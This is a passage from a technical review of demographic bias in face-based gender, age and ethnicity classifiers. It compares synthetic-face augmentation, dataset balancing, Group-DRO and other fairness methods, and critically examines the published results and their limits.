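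| Flux.2, generic prompt | 0.891 | 0.257 |
| Flux.2, balanced prompts | 0.101 | 0.201 |
| ID-Flow | 0.037 | 0.751 |

Balanced prompts removed most of the skew, but the faces were very alike, slightly more so than with the generic prompt. A developer who trained on them would have balanced groups with little variety within each. The distance column may make ID-Flow look better than it is, because the model works in the same kind of embedding used to compute the distances.

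### Testing on generated faces and on real ones

Karpukhin and colleagues tested whether such faces help with all three tasks by fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B on multiple-choice questions about the age, gender and ethnicity of the plain rendered faces. Average accuracy rose from 0.645 to 0.797, and the average gap between groups, the cross-attribute accuracy disparity, fell from 0.176 to 0.138. Much of the rise came from ethnicity, where accuracy improved by 23.3 points. On the finished scenes, accuracy rose from 0.551 to 0.700 and the disparity fell from 0.183 to 0.151.

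Generated faces didn't always help. The same training with faces from Vec2Face, another generator, lowered the model's accuracy to 0.559 and raised its disparity to 0.263.

All the test images were also generated, and each model's test images matched the style of its training set. The correct answers were the labels the pipeline had used to generate the faces. A model could therefore score well by learning how Arc2Face depicts Latino men in their forties, which may differ from how they really look. The 15-point gain on this test is weak evidence of how the model would perform on real photographs. Karpukhin and colleagues acknowledge that differences between generated and real faces could limit how well the training transfers.

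The paper's face recognition experiment does use real photographs, and it suggests that fairer results could come with a large loss of accuracy. The recognition network learned from 500,000 faces from the same pipeline and was tested on five standard collections. At a strict setting, the ethnic group with the most missed matches had a miss rate 1.10 times the overall rate, compared with 1.53 times for a network trained on Vec2Face images. But the network's average accuracy was only 76.4%, against 93.5% for the Vec2Face network. Similar error rates across groups, measured as a ratio, are easier to reach when every group's error rate is high. The paper gives two explanations for the low accuracy: balanced data can reduce overall accuracy, and the network was at an earlier stage of training. The experiment can't show how much each contributed.

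### Pretraining on generated faces and finishing on real ones

Using generated faces only for the first part of training can limit the damage from unrealistic pictures. In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) pretrain a classifier on equal numbers of generated images per cell, then freeze everything except its last layer and retrain that layer on the real, skewed photographs. Freezing the other layers keeps them from learning the skew.

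They made 5,000 images for each cell and kept the best 75%, as scored by CLIP. They compared four ways of generating the images with Stable Diffusion, a public diffusion model:

- Unmodified, with a prompt that names the gender and the age group.
- With LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights on the real photographs of one cell.
- With DreamBooth, which teaches the model a made-up word that stands for the people in 100 photographs of one cell.
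- With clustered DreamBooth, which first sorts a cell's photographs into similar-looking clusters and trains one model for each.

In the UTKFace experiment, the classifier predicted gender. Its training data contained 5,730 women, 636 girls, 934 boys and 103 men, so most female faces were adults and most male faces were children. In a more skewed version, 99.9% of the images followed the same pattern. In the CelebA experiment, the classifier predicted blond hair, which is rare among the men in that dataset. The table gives accuracy in percent.

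| Training | Gender, worst cell | Gender, average of cells | Gender at 99.9% skew, worst cell | Gender at 99.9% skew, average of cells | Blond hair, worst cell | Blond hair at 99.9% skew, worst cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs only | 74.3 | 84.5 | 31.0 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 31.7 |
| Unmodified Stable Diffusion | 62.0 | 83.3 | 67.8 | 82.7 | 76.4 | 77.1 |
| LoRA | 68.6 | 85.6 | 64.5 | 82.4 | 82.3 | 73.5 |
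| DreamBooth | 57.9 | 80.9 | 66.9 | 77.1 | 82.1 | 78.8 |
| Clustered DreamBooth | 76.0 | 83.5 | 60.5 | 80.8 | 84.1 | 81.8 |
| Group-DRO, no generated images | 81.6 | 85.9 | 30.5 | 50.3 | 88.9 | 27.2 |

All four kinds of generated image helped with hair colour. For gender, at the ordinary level of skew, three of them made the worst cell worse. Only clustered DreamBooth improved it, by 1.7 points, but the average over the four cells fell by a point. If that average weights the cells equally, the other three lost almost two points on average. Group-DRO, which changes the training objective to focus on whichever group has the highest error, did better on both the worst cell and the average without any generated faces.

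The result reverses when the skew is extreme. Group-DRO can't learn much from a cell with almost no photographs, and its accuracy on the worst cell fell to 30.5%. Every kind of generated image roughly doubled the worst cell's accuracy for gender, and unmodified Stable Diffusion did best. The fine-tuned models had no useful photographs of the missing cells to learn from, so Basu and colleagues had to generate images of girls with a model trained on boys, and of men with one trained on women. On inspection, many of these images were irrelevant or unlike the real ones.

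For gender or age prediction, this suggests that generated faces are worth trying mainly for cells that are close to empty. If the smallest cell has a hundred or more real photographs, changing the training objective may help more.

### Generated faces at prediction time

Hickmon (2025), in *D3G*, skips training altogether. CLIP normally classifies a picture by comparing it with a phrase for each possible answer, such as "a photo of a Black person". D3G also has a diffusion model draw pictures for each answer, varying the gender, age or another attribute, and compares the photograph with a mixture of the phrase and the pictures. If $u$ is CLIP's embedding of the phrase and $v$ is the average embedding of the generated pictures, the mixture is

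$$m = w\,u + (1 - w)\,v$$

and the answer is the one whose mixture lies closest to the photograph.

Hickmon tested this on 2,000 photographs of people at work. With seven ethnic categories and pictures that varied by gender, accuracy rose from 28.6% to 32.9% with one picture per prompt and to 33.6% with five. With pictures that varied by age, it rose from 25.7% to 31.0% with one picture per prompt and to 32.3% with five.

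These gains are probably overstated. D3G sets the weight $w$ by trying every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and keeping the best. This search seems to have used the test photographs. If it did, D3G could never score below CLIP, because at $w = 1$ the method is plain CLIP.

Accuracy varied widely between ethnic groups. With prompts that named only the ethnicity, D3G identified 66.4% of Black faces, 60.6% of Indian faces and 52.7% of East Asian faces, but only 11.5% of Latino, 8.9% of White and 8.8% of Southeast Asian faces. The Latino figure is three people out of 26.

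The group labels are also doubtful. The collection's makers describe it as 91% White, but Hickmon labelled the faces with the FairFace classifier, which must have put at least 40% of them in other groups. If 91% of the faces had been labelled White and D3G had recognized 8.9% of those, its overall accuracy could not have passed 17%, but it was 31.9%. Some of D3G's apparent errors on White faces, and some of its successes on other faces, may therefore come from wrong labels.

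D3G's main results cover ethnicity and profession, not age or gender. Hickmon warns that the generated pictures can contain stereotypes, that the method only offsets existing biases, and that it could make predictions less fair.

### How generators reproduce the skew of their data

A generator imitates its training data, including the proportions of different groups. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added random GAN faces to CelebA without their mirrored partners, the gap between the sexes was 19.7 points, compared with 16.1 with the partners. The classifier trained without the partners also did worse on all the fairness measures than one trained on the real photographs alone. The researchers suggest that the generated faces may have been noisier, or more skewed than the originals, but they didn't measure which.

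Image generators can exaggerate the skew in their training data as well as copy it. The faces that Flux.2 made from a generic prompt had a KL value of 0.891, while the four photo collections that Karpukhin and colleagues measured ranged from 0.449 to 0.576. None of the four is known to be Flux.2's training data, so the comparison is indirect. But a model that tends to produce the most typical picture for a prompt would exaggerate a skew. If 70% of the portraits in its training data show White people, the prompt "a portrait of a person" may produce a White face 90% of the time.

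Generating faces for each group by name evens out the group sizes but doesn't ensure variety within each group. ID-Flow was trained on about 50,000 people. Two genders, seven ethnicities and nine age bands make 126 combinations, so 28,000 generated identities, spread evenly, come to about 222 per combination. If the training data contained 40 people of some combination, the model had to generate more than five new people for each real one. Basu and colleagues found the same lack of variety in DreamBooth, a different kind of generator. Its pictures of girls covered a small range of ages and ethnic groups, and clustering the photographs first made the generated pictures more varied.

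Skew in the labels also carries over to the generated faces. ID-Flow learned what each group looks like from labels assigned by the FairFace classifier. If the classifier mislabels some Middle Eastern people as Latino, ID-Flow will learn to generate some Middle Eastern faces when asked for Latino ones. The same classifier, if used to check the results, would count those faces as correct, and the collection would look balanced.

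Generated pictures often carry small traces of the generator. If only the scarce groups have generated faces, these traces can mislead a network just as tilted or tinted copies can. The mirroring method partly avoids this by adding both faces of each pair. Ramachandran and Rattani tested the risk by training the network on the variants as if they were ordinary pictures. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 94.67% to 94.79%, but the standard deviation of the groups' accuracies rose from 1.67 to 2.11, above the 2.01 of the network trained without generated faces. Basu and colleagues likewise found that mixing generated and real pictures in a single round of training gave worse results than using them in two stages.

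## Gaps that remain after balancing

Curation and augmentation both try to give every group enough pictures, but training on equal numbers does not guarantee equal accuracy. Krishnan and colleagues tested five networks on gender prediction, and all five were least accurate for Black women.

### Five networks trained on FairFace

Krishnan and colleagues fine-tuned five networks on FairFace's training images and tested them on 10,954 other FairFace images, divided into fourteen groups by gender and ethnicity. ResNet-50, VGG-16, VGG-19 and VGGFace (VGG-16 pretrained on faces instead of everyday objects) got 91.5% to 91.9% of the faces right. Inception-v4 got 71.5% right after reaching 90% on its validation images, and the researchers suspect that it overfitted.

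Average accuracy for Black women was 74.9%. Inception-v4 lowered that average because it recognized only 44.0% of them, fewer than random guessing would. The table averages the other four networks, and accuracy for Black women is still the lowest by almost six points.

| Group | Training images, women | Accuracy, women (%) | Training images, men | Accuracy, men (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 6,137 | 82.7 | 6,096 | 88.5 |
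| Southeast Asian | 5,183 | 90.9 | 5,612 | 90.9 |
| White | 7,826 | 91.8 | 8,701 | 91.8 |
| Indian | 5,909 | 91.9 | 6,410 | 93.0 |
| East Asian | 6,141 | 92.2 | 6,146 | 91.6 |
| Middle Eastern | 2,847 | 94.3 | 6,369 | 96.2 |
| Latino | 6,715 | 94.6 | 6,652 | 93.0 |

Accuracy doesn't follow the number of training images. Middle Eastern women had by far the fewest images but the second-highest accuracy among women. Black and East Asian women had almost the same number, yet accuracy was more than nine points lower for Black women.

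The direction of the gender gap depended on the network. ResNet-50 was more accurate for men in all seven ethnic groups, while VGG-16 and VGG-19 were more accurate for women in five of the seven. Across all five networks, accuracy averaged 91.1% for men and 84.1% for women, but excluding Inception-v4 reduces the gap from 7 points to 0.9.

Krishnan and colleagues then fine-tuned on 10,143 images from UTKFace, 59% of men and none labelled Middle Eastern or Latino. The average gap between men and women grew to 18.1 points, and accuracy for Black women fell to 60.6%. The averages for the two experiments cover different networks, because the second has no results for VGG-19. Inception-v4 had a smaller gap with UTKFace than with FairFace. For the other three networks in both experiments, the gap grew from 2.0 points to 20.3, so the choice of training data mattered more than the published averages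 suggest. The larger gap is probably not mainly due to the size of the UTKFace set, which was an eighth of FairFace's, because Kärkkäinen and Joo's model trained on 9,000 FairFace images was almost equally accurate for men and women.

Later studies found smaller gaps, but classifiers often still did worst on Black women. Even Bahiru and colleagues' BalancedFace classifier recognized Black women less often than other women. Ramachandran and Rattani's first network also did worst on Black women, but starting from CLIP nearly halved the spread between the groups, so the faces alone can't explain the gaps.

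### Pretrained weights

VGGFace kept a small bias from its mostly male pretraining collection even after fine-tuning on balanced data. It was 1.7 points more accurate for men, and VGG-16 was 0.7 points more accurate for women. Pretraining made little difference for Black women, whom VGGFace recognized 82.4% of the time and VGG-16 83.8%.

### Skin tone, lighting and image quality

Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, changed the skin tone in 1,204 portraits of members of parliament, a set that closely copies the Gender Shades benchmark, and ran the altered images through IBM's commercial gender classifier. They had found that light and dark skin in these portraits differ almost entirely in brightness rather than hue, so they changed only the brightness of the skin pixels. One method shifted the brightness of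 every skin pixel by the same amount. The other reshaped the whole range of brightness to match a lighter or darker face, and its images looked more natural.

Before the researchers altered any photos, the classifier was right for 82.5% of darker-skinned women and at least 98.5% of every other group. When they lightened the skin of the 212 darker-skinned women in the photos, it correctly classified 5 more of them with the first method and 9 more with the second. When they darkened the skin of 296 lighter-skinned women, it made no new errors with the first method and two with the second.

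Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that skin tone by itself has a minimal effect. That is true for most of the faces, but 9 of 212 women is 4 points of accuracy, about a quarter of the 16-point gap between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women. In a separate experiment, described in *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021), Balakrishnan and colleagues edited attributes of faces and found that gender, hair length, age and facial hair caused bias in gender prediction, but skin colour did not.

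The portraits have high resolution and uniform lighting and poses, so poor image quality can't be the main cause of this gap. It may contribute to gaps in other collections, since NIST found that the type of photograph considerably changes the error of age estimators. Lightening the pixels can't show whether the camera recorded less detail on dark skin, because it doesn't restore missing detail. Krishnan and colleagues mention the way skin reflects light as a possible cause but didn't test it.

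### Hair and makeup

The evidence for hair length is stronger. Of 33 darker-skinned women whom IBM's classifier misclassified as men, 29 had short hair. The table gives the percentage of women it correctly classified as women.

| Hair | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 75 | 90 |
| Long | 92 | 99.5 |

Short hair was also more common among the darker-skinned women in the portraits (72%) than among the lighter-skinned women (46%). These figures imply that if only 46% of the darker-skinned women had worn short hair, accuracy for them would have been about 84% instead of 80%, which accounts for a little over a quarter of the gap.

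Muthukumar and colleagues cropped the pictures to the face to remove hair and trained new classifiers on celebrity photographs, but the gap between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women persisted. One classifier recognized 66.3% of darker-skinned women and 80.6% of lighter-skinned women, and a more accurate one recognized 82.5% and 97.6%.

They also searched for the smallest part of each face that would produce the same answer on its own. For women, these parts were mostly the eyes, cheeks and lips, which were often pink or red. For men, they were the nose and forehead. The researchers suspect that the network learned to associate makeup with women because its training pictures were of celebrities. The evidence is indirect, since they used a small network of their own instead of IBM's and didn't add or remove makeup to see whether the answer changed. They recommend varying profession,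 cultural norms and economic status in training data, as well as ethnicity.

Singh, Balakrishnan and Perona (2021), in *Matched sample selection with GANs for mitigating attribute confounding*, controlled for many visible attributes at once, though their task was face recognition. They paired photographs of men and women who looked alike in other respects, such as age and skin tone. Several open-source systems still recognized the women less accurately.

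### Face shape

Krishnan and colleagues suggest that Black women's faces are shaped more like Black men's than like other women's. They took 500 men and 500 women from each ethnic group, had software mark 68 points on each face, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and grouped the faces into two clusters by the positions of these points. Among women, 96.8% of the Black faces fell into one cluster and 63.2% of the non-Black faces into the other. When they clustered only Black faces, 88.3% of the women and 64.8% of the men were in the same cluster.

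The second test included only Black faces, so it can't show that Black men and women resemble each other more than, say, White men and women do. The positions of the points also depend on how the head is turned, and the software may place them less accurately on some faces than on others. Even if the explanation is right, the gap may not be permanent. A network that has mostly learned to recognize other women may need more pictures of Black women than an equal share provides.

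### Wrong labels

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, divide a group's error into three parts. Noise, $N$, is the error that even the best possible model would make because labels are inconsistent. Bias, $B$, is the error from being unable to fit the training data, and variance, $V$, is the extra error on new pictures. The gap between groups $A$ and $B$ is then

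$$E = \left|(N_A + B_A + V_A) - (N_B + B_B + V_B)\right|$$

If annotators got the gender wrong for 1% of the test faces in one group and 4% in another, a model that was always right would still show an accuracy gap of 3 points, and no training set could close it. Zietlow and colleagues set label noise to zero because most datasets keep only one label per picture, but this ignores disagreement between annotators that still exists.

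Wrong test labels probably explain little of the gap on the parliamentary portraits, because the gender of a public figure is easy to check. Label errors probably matter more for ethnicity, where human raters confuse some of the categories.

### Features that go along with the label

Balancing also does nothing about features that nobody labelled. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, studied networks that recognize objects and actions in pictures of people. They trained a second program, the attacker, to guess a person's gender from the network's predictions alone. They trained another attacker to guess it from the correct labels, after randomly changing some of the labels to make them as inaccurate as the network. The difference between the attackers' success rates is the bias amplification:

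$$\Delta = \lambda_M(a) - \lambda_D(a)$$

Here $\lambda_M(a)$ is the success rate using predictions from a network with accuracy $a$, and $\lambda_D(a)$ is the success rate using labels of the same accuracy.

The researchers then discarded pictures until each object appeared about equally often with men and with women. This reduced the attacker's success rate with the correct labels from 67.7% to 53.2%, close to guessing. But amplification barely changed, from 9.9 points to 10.4 for objects and from 20.5 to 21.6 for actions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the networks relied on unlabelled features. For example, if children often appear in pictures of cooking, and more often with women than with men, a network may predict "cooking" too often for women even when equal numbers of men and women cook. Some of the amplification may be an artefact, because the attacker received graded scores from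 the network, which carry more information than the yes-or-no labels it received from the collection.

Makeup could play the same role in a gender classifier. A collection can have equal numbers of women from every ethnic group but unequal numbers who wear makeup or have short hair.

Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2022), in *Assessing Demographic Bias Transfer from Dataset to Model*, found that balancing helped with one kind of skew but not another. They trained a network to recognize facial expressions, using ethnicity and gender labels from the FairFace classifier. White faces made up 64% of the pictures, but ethnicity was only weakly related to expression. Men and women were almost equal in number, but men made up 72% of the angry faces. The disparity in the table is how far each group's TPR falls below the best group's, on average, so 0 means no gap. Each figure averages ten training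 runs.

| Training set | Images | Accuracy (%) | Disparity by ethnicity | Disparity by gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 36,907 | 48.4 | 0.284 | 0.144 |
| Balanced by ethnicity | 32,452 | 45.7 | 0.297 | 0.177 |
| Unbalanced | 102,204 | 51.1 | 0.289 | 0.157 |
| Balanced by gender within each expression | 117,790 | 51.8 | 0.273 | 0.091 |

Balancing by gender removed the link between men and anger and cut the gender disparity by about 40% with no loss of accuracy. Balancing by ethnicity made the training set more even but did not make the results more even. This fits Cao and colleagues' experiment, in which balancing ages improved fairness between ethnic groups more than balancing the groups themselves.

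### Fairness methods that make the worst-served group worse off

Some of the attempts to close these gaps reduce accuracy for the people they are meant to help. Zietlow and colleagues compared seven published methods on CelebA, where the task was to predict 13 attributes such as smiling, eyeglasses and grey hair, and the groups were men and women:

- Oversampling, which gives rare combinations of attribute and gender more weight.
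- Joint outputs, where the network predicts the attribute and the gender together.
- Separate outputs, where men and women have their own final layers on a shared network.
- Adversarial training, which penalizes the network when a second program can read a person's gender from its internal description of the picture.
- Mirrored faces, the GAN method of Ramaswamy and colleagues.
- A TPR penalty, which adds the squared difference between the average scores of men and women who have the attribute to the training objective.
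- Fair Mixup, which blends pictures from the two groups.

The table gives each method's change in percentage points relative to the same network trained without it. The last two rows show Zietlow and colleagues' own method.

| Method | Accuracy, better-served gender | Accuracy, worse-served gender | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversampling | −0.3 | −0.5 | −7.5 |
| Joint outputs | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
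| Separate outputs | −0.6 | −0.6 | −5.6 |
| Adversarial training | −0.5 | −1.4 | +3.7 |
| Mirrored faces | −0.4 | −0.3 | −3.4 |
| TPR penalty | 0.0 | −2.3 | −8.8 |
| Fair Mixup | −3.4 | −5.1 | −4.4 |
| g-SMOTE | +0.1 | +0.2 | +2.6 |
| Adaptive g-SMOTE | 0.0 | +0.2 | +1.7 |

All seven published methods lowered accuracy for the worse-served gender, although six of them narrowed the gap in true positive rate (TPR). The TPR penalty narrowed it most, but did so by lowering the TPR for both genders, from 73.9% to 56.1% for the better-served gender and from 61.3% to 52.3% for the other.

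The result depends partly on the measure. Oversampling raised the true positive rate (TPR) for the worse-served gender from 57.1% to 59.7%, and separate outputs raised it to 66.1%. Both methods found more of the people who have the attribute but made more mistakes about those who don't. By contrast, Zietlow and colleagues' method raised accuracy slightly and lowered the TPR. They prefer accuracy because a model that always answers yes has a perfect TPR. Many of the differences are only a few tenths of a point.

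They explain the losses with their three-part formula. A large network can fit its training pictures almost perfectly, which makes the bias close to zero for both groups. With the noise also set to zero, only the variance remains:

$$E \approx |V_A - V_B|$$

When a network already gets nearly every training picture right for both groups, a penalty on gaps in the training set has almost nothing to correct. The gap appears only on new pictures. A method can narrow it by making the network less accurate overall, since a network that guesses at random is equally accurate for both groups.

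### Augmentation aimed at the worst-served group

Variance falls when the training set becomes larger and more varied, so Zietlow and colleagues generate new faces for whichever group has the lowest accuracy at that point in training:

1. Keep the original training set, and make a second copy that will grow.
2. At each training step, draw a batch of pictures at random from one of the two sets and update the network.
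3. Measure each group's accuracy on separate, held-out pictures.
4. Generate new faces for the group with the lowest accuracy, add them to the growing copy, and return to step 2.

The generator, g-SMOTE, converts a photograph into a GAN's latent vector and finds the nearest vectors with the same label. It picks a few of these neighbours at random (three worked best), chooses a random point in the region between them and the original, and has the GAN draw the face at that point. The new face gets the label they share. To make every part of the region equally likely, it adds the corner points $p_1, p_2, \dots$ one at a time:

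$$\rho_1 = p_1, \qquad \rho_{i+1} = u^{1/i}\,\rho_i + (1 - u^{1/i})\,p_{i+1}$$

where $u$ is a new random number between 0 and 1 at each step. Without the exponent, the points would crowd towards the last corner.

Targeting made little difference when the groups were men and women, because ordinary g-SMOTE helped both about equally. With 10,000 training pictures, adaptive g-SMOTE raised the lower of the two genders' accuracies on the "Young" label from 82.3% to 83.0%. Targeting mattered more with four groups, defined by gender and by whether the person had the attribute. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 32 attributes.

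| Training | All faces, 10,000 images | Worst cell, 10,000 images | All faces, 160,000 images | Worst cell, 160,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No generated faces | 85.7 | 62.2 | 87.4 | 61.7 |
| g-SMOTE | 85.2 | 63.5 | 87.3 | 61.8 |
| Adaptive g-SMOTE | 84.9 | 64.4 | 85.8 | 68.1 |

Sixteen times as many photographs with the same skew raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points but did not improve the worst cell. Adaptive g-SMOTE raised the worst cell by 6.3 points on the full set but lowered overall accuracy by 1.6 points, so accuracy fell in other cells. The smallest cells can hold as little as 0.3% of the photographs, so gains there barely change overall accuracy.

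Zietlow and colleagues advise developers to judge a model by its worst-served group and to collect more pictures of that group. Following this advice, developers would give Black women more than an equal share of the pictures in a set like FairFace. None of the studies here tested this approach on gender, age or ethnicity.

### When closing a gap costs accuracy

Some studies did narrow gaps without reducing overall performance. Kärkkäinen and Joo used FairFace, which supplied photographs of different people, and Zhang, He and colleagues used faces edited to remove a misleading link. Both added new information to the training set.

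Balancing is more likely to hurt performance when it discards images. Wang and colleagues cut 22,826 training images to 6,156 to balance men and women across objects, and the network's F1 score, a combined measure of missed objects and false alarms, fell from 53.8 to 42.9. Panić's age estimators that performed most equally across groups also came from removing images.

A gender classifier can also make fewer errors on one gender by making more on the other, without learning better features. If it labels too many women as men, moving the boundary between "male" and "female" corrects some of those errors but misclassifies some men. The large fall in men's accuracy under pseudo-balancing in *Fairness Without Labels* may be partly due to such a shift. Better features, which separate the faces more clearly, can improve accuracy for both genders.

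### Methods that change the training

Balancing can be combined with a different training method. *Improving Bias in Facial Attribute Classification* (Patel and Kisku, 2024) collects published results for several such methods on FairFace's test images. Multi-task training predicts gender, age and ethnicity together, and consistency training trains the network to make the same prediction for altered versions of a picture. The table gives gender accuracy in percent. The first row is the average for men and women from Ramachandran and Rattani's network, trained on FairFace without any special method. The last row is from *Leveraging Text Guidance for Enhancing Demographic Fairness in Gender Classification* (Krishnan, 2025), which used a network trained on CelebA.

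| Method | Black | East Asian | Indian | White | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.5 | 94.5 | 95.2 | 94.2 | 1.84 |
| Adversarial training | 87.7 | 91.9 | 93.7 | 94.0 | 2.51 |
| Multi-task training | 91.3 | 94.5 | 95.1 | 95.0 | 1.55 |
| Generated variants | 91.6 | 95.3 | 95.4 | 94.9 | 1.54 |
| Consistency training | 90.8 | 93.6 | 94.5 | 94.6 | 1.51 |
| Text guidance | 81.0 | 88.4 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 3.43 |

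Black faces had the lowest accuracy with every method. The best methods raised accuracy on Black faces by about a percentage point over ordinary training, and adversarial training lowered it. The results come from different studies, so differences of a point mean little. Patel and Kisku list their own model beside these methods at 95.07%, but that figure is for predicting ethnicity, while the others appear to be for gender.

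Text guidance uses a caption for each training picture, written by an image-captioning model or assembled from CelebA's labels. One version trains the network to judge whether a picture and caption match. The other version did better. It combines the internal representations of the picture and caption before predicting gender, and also trains a small module to estimate the caption's representation from the picture, so the finished classifier doesn't need captions.

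Training a network on captions as well as CelebA pictures, rather than on the pictures alone, raised its overall accuracy on FairFace's test images from 84.3% to 87.7% and its accuracy for Black women from 64.2% to 77.0%. A CLIP-based network also trained on CelebA was more accurate for Black women (80.1%), but its accuracy varied more across the groups, with a standard deviation of 4.82 against 4.22 for the network trained with captions.

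Four of the five networks that Krishnan and colleagues trained on FairFace in 2020 did better than text guidance on the same test images, with 91.5% to 91.9% accuracy overall and an average of 82.7% for Black women. Those networks had the advantage of training on the same kind of picture, but the result was similar on UTKFace, which neither the text-guided network nor Ramachandran and Rattani's FairFace network had trained on. The standard deviation of the groups' accuracies on UTKFace was 4.26 with text guidance and 1.96 for the FairFace network, which used no special method. On these tests, the choice of photographs mattered more than the training method. Krishnan didn't train the text-guided network on FairFace, so the experiments can't show whether captions would add anything to balanced data.
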